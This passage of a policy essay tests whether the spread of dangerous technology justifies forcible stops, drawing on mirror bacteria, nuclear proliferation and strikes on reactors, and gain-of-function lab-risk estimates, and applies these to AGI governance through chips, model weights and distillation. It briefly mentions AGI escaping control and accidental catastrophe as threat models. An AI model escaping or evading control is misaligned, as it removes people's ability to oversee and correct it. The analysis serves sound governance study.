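Force might still be defensible as a last resort. Suppose that in 2045 the evidence of danger has held up, a laboratory is about to create mirror bacteria, and its government refuses to intervene. Many people who would never have supported bombing a recombinant DNA laboratory might accept an attack on this one. Critics of the proliferation argument therefore cannot use mirror bacteria as a case where force would be absurd however strong the evidence of danger became. But the attack would have one target, and it would follow years of funding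 bans, inspections and negotiations.

### Whether AGI could follow the same course

The case helps defenders of the proliferation argument answer critics, who often suspect that anyone who says "never build this" is hostile to technology or has mistaken science fiction for evidence. Neither is true of Glass and Adamala, who reached their conclusion by reasoning about an organism that does not exist. They still support the rest of synthetic biology, so taking the scale premise seriously in one case did not commit them to banning everything else.

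The mirror bacteria case gives much less support to the claim that someone must seize control. The signers accepted a version of the scale premise about as strong as Yudkowsky's, then published their reasoning, briefed governments and asked funders to withhold money. So far this has worked very well, without anyone having to make threats.

AGI lacks several of the features that made this possible, most importantly low commercial value. Researchers can pursue most of the medical uses of mirror biology with molecules alone, so a ban on mirror cells sacrifices little, even if Zhu is right that a ban on mirror ribosomes would sacrifice more. AI companies can sell each improvement on the way to AGI, and the systems that worry people most are likely to be among the most useful, so a ban would take away the companies' main business.

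Mirror bacteria were also at least a decade away when the scientists warned about them, and no company's future depended on them, whereas leading AI companies openly aim to build AGI and have hired thousands of people to do it. A fairly natural boundary also separates a mirror molecule from a cell that reproduces, although scientists dispute how far short of the cell to stop. AI researchers have no comparable boundary between a merely powerful system and one that could kill everyone.

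The first of these differences could disappear. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a future drug company announcing that it would build mirror life, keep it contained and make it completely safe. Like AI developers now, such a company would have a product to sell and confidence in its own precautions. Scientists gave up their own plans in 2024, but they might find it much harder to stop a company.

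## Civilian nuclear power: does dangerous capability spread with useful technology?

Unlike mirror bacteria, which have no market yet, nuclear reactors had buyers almost from the start. The Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to an electricity grid in 1954, nine years after the first atomic bombs, and companies were soon selling reactors abroad. Many experts expected nuclear weapons to spread along with reactors. As Miller (2017) recalls in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a 1946 report to the US Secretary of State found that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy needed the same industry and technology. On that view, every country that wanted nuclear electricity would end up close to being able to build a bomb, so nuclear power is a good test of the spread premise.

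### How a reactor program can lead to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium whose nuclei split easily enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. A civilian program can supply this fissile material through enrichment or reprocessing.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of it, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. The isotopes behave alike chemically, so plants separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others leaves 7 in 140, or 5 percent, which is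 reactor fuel. Removing another 132 leaves 7 in 8, which is close to weapons grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but by the usual measure of enrichment effort, making reactor fuel still takes about two-thirds of the work needed to make bomb material.

Every uranium-fueled reactor produces plutonium when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays inside the intensely radioactive spent fuel until someone reprocesses it, which means dissolving the fuel and chemically separating the plutonium. Some countries reprocess spent fuel to recycle the plutonium as fuel and to reduce waste. Miller notes that plutonium from ordinary power reactors is usable in weapons, although other reactor types are better at producing it.

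A country that buys its fuel abroad and never reprocesses it has reactors but no bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors concentrate on this material because producing it takes large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a team could assemble the weapon in a small laboratory.

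The chokepoint is imperfect. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own centrifuges, and that a centrifuge plant would be easy to hide. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for electricity, medicine and agriculture. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace. It was nearly the opposite of a forcible stop, since the leading country offered to share its technology in return for promises about its use.

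The IAEA opened in 1957. Governments gave it little material to look after, and its main work became safeguards, checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a country's accounts with their own measurements, put seals on containers, install cameras and examine operating records. They can report suspected diversion, but they cannot stop a government that has decided to build a bomb.

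The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons if they promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Every other member agreed not to have nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment and reprocessing. Miller quotes critics who call this a "giant loophole", because a member can openly acquire nearly everything a bomb requires. A member can also leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

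India exposed the weakness of Atoms for Peace much earlier. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, in exchange for a promise of peaceful use but without IAEA safeguards. India built its own reprocessing plant, extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and in May 1974 set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. This did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had never signed it.

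Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear facilities, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. During the 1970s American officials also opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, they either blocked the sale or tightened the safeguards on it in every case.

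The next major reform came after 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a large weapons program at sites it had never declared. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Governments could learn from failures like this one because each meant, at worst, one more country with a few bombs.

### The forecast of 25 nuclear states

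In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. By the end of the 1970s, about seven did, counting India and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

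The spread of nuclear weapons has slowed. The first five countries took 19 years to get the bomb, the next four took 42, and no country has joined them since 2006. Five more countries took about 22 years to follow the United States, compared with the two years that Yudkowsky expects for AGI.

Kennedy may still have been right despite this record, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and his forecast described what might happen if diplomacy failed. Miller suggests that such fears were partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because they led governments to adopt the controls that kept down the number of nuclear-armed states. If Miller is right, the record counts against the delay premise as well as the spread premise, unless six decades of restraint only postponed the catastrophe.

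Many more countries than the nine with nuclear weapons could build a bomb if they decided to. Japan, for example, has enrichment technology and tonnes of separated plutonium. According to Miller, 28 countries with nuclear energy programs made no serious attempt to get the bomb between 1945 and 2009. They include Japan, Sweden, Finland and both Germanys, all of which faced serious threats.

Few countries have nuclear weapons partly because many that could build them did not want them. This would be less reassuring for AGI if Yudkowsky is right about accidents. A country can generate nuclear electricity for decades without making a bomb, but in his account a laboratory destroys the world by building the AGI it set out to build.

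### Do civilian programs cause weapons programs?

Political scientists have tried to determine whether peaceful nuclear technology makes countries more likely to seek the bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied agreements under which one country helps another with reactors, materials, training or research. His companion paper, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, draws on more than 2,000 such agreements from 1950 to 2000. Fuhrmann used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to test whether countries that received more help were more likely to begin a weapons program or acquire a bomb.

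He found that they were, especially if they later faced a military threat. The result held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. He argues that peaceful aid makes a bomb program cheaper and more likely to succeed, which tempts leaders when they feel threatened.

Causation could also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign more agreements. Agreements are a loose measure of the nuclear technology a country has. Miller counts more than twenty countries that signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor in the period Fuhrmann studied.

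Miller looked instead at countries that had power reactors. His data have one entry for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 and record whether the country began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year. The result depends on whether a reactor still under construction counts as an energy program. The numbers of weapons programs in this table are calculated from the percentages he reports.

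| What counts as an energy program | Yearly chance of starting a weapons program, with an energy program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (1 start in 592 country-years) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |

These comparisons rest on very few cases. In the first row, one more weapons program in a country with a working reactor would have reversed the result. That case is Argentina, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

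Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrialized, which could itself affect whether they seek a bomb. Miller therefore ran nine regressions, combining three measures of an energy program with three sets of controls. Energy programs were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of them, and the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. When he counted reactors under construction and controlled for wealth and industry, an energy program raised the odds by about 40 percent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. He acknowledges that weapons programs are too rare for such tests to detect small effects reliably.

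An energy program did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy program succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had none. North Korea is hard to classify, and counting it as having a program would make the success rates 50 percent with a program and about 29 percent without one.

Miller has two explanations for the weak link between nuclear energy programs and weapons. Foreign companies, inspectors and intelligence agencies all watch an energy program, and having one makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programs, but only 12 produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so sanctions could cut off the fuel supply of most of the others. A government that wants a bomb may do better without an energy program. In 1983 Iraq was secretly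 working on enrichment, but the CIA saw no identifiable weapons program there, partly because it assumed Iraq would need a large foreign reactor.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Miller deliberately leaves out research reactors and general nuclear know-how, because nobody can build a bomb without some of either. India's plutonium came from a research reactor that generated no electricity. The evidence largely rules out power stations as a cause of weapons programs, but not the training, research reactors and fuel technology that often come with them. For the spread premise, this means that the dangerous part of a useful technology can spread much more slowly than the rest, if the two can be physically separated and someone controls the dangerous part.

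### Where states used force

States have often tried to stop nuclear technology by force, and critics who call doing so absurd have to account for that. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann finds that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials more than a dozen times since 1941. According to an introduction to the paper, many of the targeted programs were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. But the attackers chose particular programs that they believed would lead to a bomb, and no state has tried to destroy every reactor in the world.

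In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Many people credit the raid with keeping Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter doubts this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that Iraq had meant to use the reactor to gain experience, in case it later obtained a better one without safeguards.

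In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a secret weapons program. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The program ended because Iraq lost a war that other countries fought mainly for other reasons, and then faced intrusive inspections.

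*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, judges the attacks more favorably. It argues that the attacks on Iraq and on a Syrian reactor near Deir ez-Zor, which Israel destroyed in September 2007, delayed both programs much longer than the technical damage alone would have. Syria is the better example because it never rebuilt the reactor, but civil war broke out there in 2011, so nobody can tell how long the raid alone would have delayed the program. INSS also warns that Israel's enemies learned from both attacks and made later targets harder to hit.

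### Iran since 2025

Iran had built its Fordow enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and on June 22 the United States bombed Fordow and the sites at Natanz and Isfahan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, a leaked preliminary intelligence report estimated that the American bombs had set the program back by less than six months. The White House called that estimate "flat-out wrong".

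The attacks also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in September on procedures for inspectors to return, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a second, longer campaign that again hit nuclear sites. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

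The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the first attacks began. In the example of 1,000 atoms, about 12 are left at that level, 7 of them uranium-235, and removing four of the others would bring the uranium to roughly weapons grade. The stockpile contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard. The IAEA could not determine how much of the stockpile remained or where it was, and had no current count of Iran's centrifuges. It inspected Bushehr in early June but had no access to any of the other declared facilities.

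Experts disagree about how much the two campaigns achieved, partly because they are measuring different things. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, found that the attacks had killed key personnel, wrecked facilities and badly disrupted the work of turning fissile material into a weapon, according to Vilches Arguello (2026), *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* quotes Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks the capability "is largely still there". Both could be right, since Iran might have lost much of its ability to build a weapon but kept the uranium, which is usually the hardest part to obtain.

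Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, is more concerned about what Iran now wants. In *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, he accepts that the war set back Iran's capabilities but expects it to leave a weakened, embittered government more determined to build a bomb. That would repeat what Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq. It is still a prediction, and as of late 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb.

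By November 2026 the danger was harder to measure than before the first attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reports that Iran, then negotiating with the United States, refused to send its uranium abroad. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) names the uranium and the inspectors' lack of access as obstacles to a deal while Trump was considering further attacks.

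Force has worked best against a single unfinished reactor, as in Syria, and much less well against knowledge and equipment that a government could move underground. In Iraq and Iran, far stronger attackers did not permanently end either country's nuclear program from the air, and their attacks made what remained harder to see. Anyone planning to stop rival AI projects by force would have to expect the same.

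### What stopping reactors would have cost

A forcible stop on all nuclear technology in the 1950s would also have prevented nuclear electricity, and countries would have burned more coal and gas. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900 deaths.

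To get the larger number, they multiplied the electricity that reactors had produced by the deaths that fossil fuels would have caused per unit of electricity. The result depends mostly on which fuel would have replaced the reactors. They assumed almost entirely coal, which in their figures kills about ten times as many people per unit as natural gas. Their forecasts for the first half of this century range from about 420,000 deaths prevented if gas is the alternative to about 7 million if it is coal. They also applied death rates from European studies to the whole world, which probably understates the harm in crowded countries with dirtier power stations.

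Germany provides more direct evidence, because its government began closing reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have operated if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and cost about 12 billion dollars a year in total. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths.

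The German estimate is more reliable than the global one because it models which plants replaced the reactors. But it assumes the closures did not affect the growth of wind and solar power. If they led Germany to build renewables faster, the estimate is too high. The monetary figure also depends on the value the economists assign to a human life. Neither assumption seems likely to reverse the conclusion, because the economists found that the phase-out would be worthwhile only if the risk or cost of a nuclear accident were far higher than the evidence suggests.

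These estimates support Aaronson's complaint about the anti-nuclear movement, but they leave out the weapons risk that the proliferation argument is about. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If civilian nuclear technology had raised the chance of such a war by 1.84 percentage points between 1971 and 2009, it would have caused as many deaths on average as Kharecha and Hansen think it prevented. An effect that large is possible, since India got its first plutonium with civilian aid and has since fought a nuclear-armed neighbor. But it would take a much smaller effect to justify stricter rules on reprocessing than to justify closing every power station.

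People in 1953 could have foreseen part of the harm, even though nobody had counted deaths this way. In December 1952, smog from coal smoke had killed about 4,000 people in London, by the official estimate at the time. People in 1953 could also see that a forcible stop was impractical, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb and was building reactors.

### Uranium, chips and model weights

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that do so. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", adapts Eisenhower's plan. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Critics object that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect, and developed mostly by private companies. Hatz thinks the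 comparison is still useful, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

In AI, chips are the closest match to fissile material. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes huge numbers of them in data centers that use as much electricity as a city. But millions of chips are already in use around the world, and they can be reused after each training run. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is and know how far it is from a bomb. They could also measure how much computing a training run uses, but nobody knows what amount would make the resulting model dangerous.

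Better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computing needed, whatever it is. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, reaching the same level takes one sixty-fourth as much computing after four years, and progress since 2023 has probably been faster. A limit on chips that stopped everyone but a few companies today would stop far fewer actors by the end of the decade. Centrifuges have become cheaper too, but physics sets a minimum on how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs.

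Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the part of AI least like uranium, because anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even with spies inside the American project.

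Rivals can also learn from a model whose weights remain secret. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Nuclear technology has no comparable shortcut, since a country cannot make plutonium by studying another country's. But distillation works only if the developer can query the stronger model, and it still requires chips and a reasonably capable model to start from. A company that kept its first AGI for internal use would deny rivals this method, but it could not sell access to the model.

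AI may even weaken the nuclear chokepoint. Allison and Herzog worry that language models could replace some of the expert knowledge needed to design centrifuges or weapons, and that 3D printing could produce parts that export controls now restrict. Their model tracks the difference between a country's ability to hide a bomb program and the world's ability to detect one. Detection starts ahead, 50 to 20, but concealment improves smoothly and quickly while detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. The scores are illustrative, and the model is not meant as a forecast. Language models also cannot supply uranium, so anyone seeking a bomb would still have to mine, buy or steal it.

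The spread premise therefore looks stronger for AGI than it did for the bomb, but how strong depends on the stage of development. Governments can watch chip factories and large data centers, much as they watch enrichment plants, before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once someone has trained one, a single theft or publication of its weights could give it to every actor with enough chips to run it.

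## Gain-of-function research: a case where the worry may prove right

The main danger of gain-of-function research is an accident at an ordinary laboratory, which could cause a pandemic without anyone intending harm, whereas a reactor program leads to a bomb only if a government decides to build one. Yudkowsky expects AGI to go wrong through accident in much the same way, so gain-of-function research is a better test than nuclear power of whether the spread premise holds among well-meaning people.

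Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes disease more readily, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Some of the work makes a virus safer for people, as when virologists adapt a flu strain to grow in eggs, which weakens it in humans. The dispute is over experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or deadly in people. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) concerns pathogens that could be very contagious and very deadly and are not yet circulating among people.

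### The ferret experiments and the rules since 2011

In 2011 two teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. About 60 percent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* identifies the main fear as an accidental release that starts a pandemic. It also traces the money for both experiments to a single NIH grant program.

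An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. In January of that year, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Klotz and Sylvester report that 22 virologists then announced plans for similar work on another bird flu, H7N9. By 2017, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*.

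In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the ban in December 2017 and added an extra review before any grant (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The NIH then ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

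The replacement is the July 2026 policy that also bars funding for mirror organisms. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade immunity or drugs, and reviving an extinct one. It bans funding for research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. Projects that merely might produce such an outcome go to an independent review board, which must confirm that they fall outside the ban. Work done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

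The older suspension stays in force until the funding agencies issue their own guidance and the reviews are running. The policy gives two different deadlines for that guidance, mid-November 2026 in one part and mid-January 2027 in another. In September, Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

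The same article quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, as saying that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The policy's definition is so loose that researchers can't easily tell in advance whether it covers their work. Other scientists fear the loss of useful research. The American Society for Microbiology said in a statement that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

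### The risk per laboratory-year

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. American laboratories that handled dangerous agents reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, between 2004 and 2010. This was over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), so the infection rate was about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5 and 60 percent, which implies a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

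Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the toll:

- Lowest: 0.0001 × 2 million = 200 per laboratory-year
- Highest: 0.001 × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million per laboratory-year

The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a lower figure of 2,000, which results from combining the lowest toll with the highest probability.

Ten laboratories working for 20 years make 200 laboratory-years. By the formula for many independent actors, the chance of at least one pandemic is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200, or about 2 percent, at the lower yearly risk and 1 − (1 − 0.001)^200, or about 18 percent, at the higher one. With the 14 laboratories of 2017, the range is 3 to 24 percent. Even if no other laboratory took up the work, those 14 would have an even chance of causing a pandemic within about 50 years at the higher risk and 500 years at the lower one. The work therefore doesn't have to spread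 much for a pandemic to become likely sooner or later, provided that the yearly risk doesn't fall.

Fouchier replied that the risk had already fallen, at least in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he started from the same American records and lowered the estimate step by step. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly all of the steps in their *Reply* (2015).

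| Fouchier's adjustment | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, per worker | About 14 | Laboratories in other countries have had viral infections, and many go unreported |
| Airtight cabinets, experienced staff, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | The 0.2 percent rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
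| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure, and the altered strain may resist the drug |
| Vaccinated, treated workers give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | There are no data for this number, and an infection may spread before anyone detects it |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what could happen in people |

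Together these steps lower the risk by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that his ten-person laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once every 33 billion years.

The two factors of 100 matter most, and there is little evidence for either. The first adjustment is also weaker than it looks. The American records contain no viral infections, but if the true rate were 0.15 percent per laboratory-year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer the record of one NIH institute's laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3. That is about 1 percent per full-time worker per year, more than 600 times the rate Fouchier started with.

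Precautions inside a laboratory also do nothing once a dangerous sample has left it. In three incidents that became public in 2014, workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax, Ebola and bird flu material out of high-containment laboratories, believing it was harmless or uncontaminated. Laboratory workers caught SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Some people attribute the 1977 flu epidemic to a research accident. Fouchier says nobody knows what happened, and points out that flu researchers at the time worked with little containment and tested live strains on people.

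Ord and his colleagues showed, using particle accelerators, that the possibility of a flawed argument matters most when the estimate of risk is very low, as Fouchier's is. If there is a 1 percent chance that his reasoning fails and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right instead, the risk is at least one in a million per laboratory-year, over 30,000 times his estimate. He was also describing one unusually careful laboratory, and whether a pandemic happens depends more on the least careful one.

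A later analysis by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific was much closer to his critics. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the firm's estimate of a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in this research in the United States causes a pandemic. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, for a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. Over 20 years that comes to between 0.3 and 15 percent, which is a very wide range, but even the low end is not negligible.

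Fouchier's comparison with natural pandemics is a better argument. Natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3 percent a year. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would add 0.14 to 1.4 percentage points to that. If the laboratories' experiments made natural pandemics much less likely or less deadly, the experiments could save more people than they put at risk.

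That depends on how well spread among ferrets predicts spread among people. Fouchier now thought his viruses would probably spread less well in humans, though in 2011 he had called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that this defense weakens the case for doing the experiments. If only one altered strain in four is dangerous to people, the risk is a quarter of their estimate, which is still very high. But health officials who watch for the same mutations in wild viruses will be tracking a harmless strain three times out of four. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, would allow such experiments only if their benefits outweighed the risks and no safer research could provide those benefits. The second condition seems harder to meet.

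### Where COVID-19 came from

The COVID-19 pandemic may have been the kind of accident that critics of this research feared. American intelligence agencies disagree about its origin. In a report declassified in June 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought the first human infection most likely came from an animal. The FBI and the Department of Energy thought a laboratory incident more likely, and the CIA was undecided. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence. In the 2023 report, almost all the agencies thought the virus was not genetically engineered, and all thought it was not developed as a weapon.

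In June 2025, the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the weight of the available evidence favored COVID-19 having spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it asked for, including details of the work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan.

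The main published studies point to the city's Huanan market. *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Worobey, Levy and colleagues, 2022) found that the homes of the earliest known patients clustered around the market, including the homes of patients with no known connection to it. *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Crits-Christoph, Levy and colleagues, 2024) found genetic material from raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals in the part of the market where the virus was most common. Critics reply that doctors may have looked hardest for cases near the market, and nobody has found an infected animal there.

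The evidence for an accident is circumstantial. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had a large collection of bat coronaviruses and did some of its work on them at biosafety level 2, with much weaker containment than Fouchier's laboratory had. In 2018 it was a partner in a proposal to modify such viruses, but DARPA, the American defense research agency, turned the proposal down. The published evidence favors an animal origin, but records that China has not released could change that.

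If the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, researchers studying how to prevent pandemics caused one that killed at least 7 million people, and Fouchier's estimate can't be applied to the whole field. Even then, a ban on gain-of-function experiments might not have prevented it, since a researcher could have caught an unmodified virus while collecting or storing samples. The harm was also limited, because companies had vaccines within a year and governments could still change the rules for laboratories.

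If the virus came from an animal, the pandemic supports Fouchier's view that nature is the greater danger, but it hardly changes the estimates of laboratory risk. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would have an 87 to 99 percent chance of causing no pandemic in a decade, so a clean record would not show that they are safe.

### Yudkowsky's test

Yudkowsky has cited gain-of-function research to challenge people who would rather rely on institutions than on a pivotal act. In 2022 he responded to a proposal that humanity openly develop the means to destroy computing hardware, for use if an AGI escaped or an irresponsible country was building one. He thought this was obviously impossible in real life, and told its supporters to first get gain-of-function research banned, which "should be vastly simpler".

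The challenge is reasonable. Gain-of-function research has few practitioners and little commercial value, and most people can understand its danger. Governments fund much of it, so they can stop a good deal of it by withholding money. If they can't restrain even this research, a worldwide halt to AGI looks unlikely.

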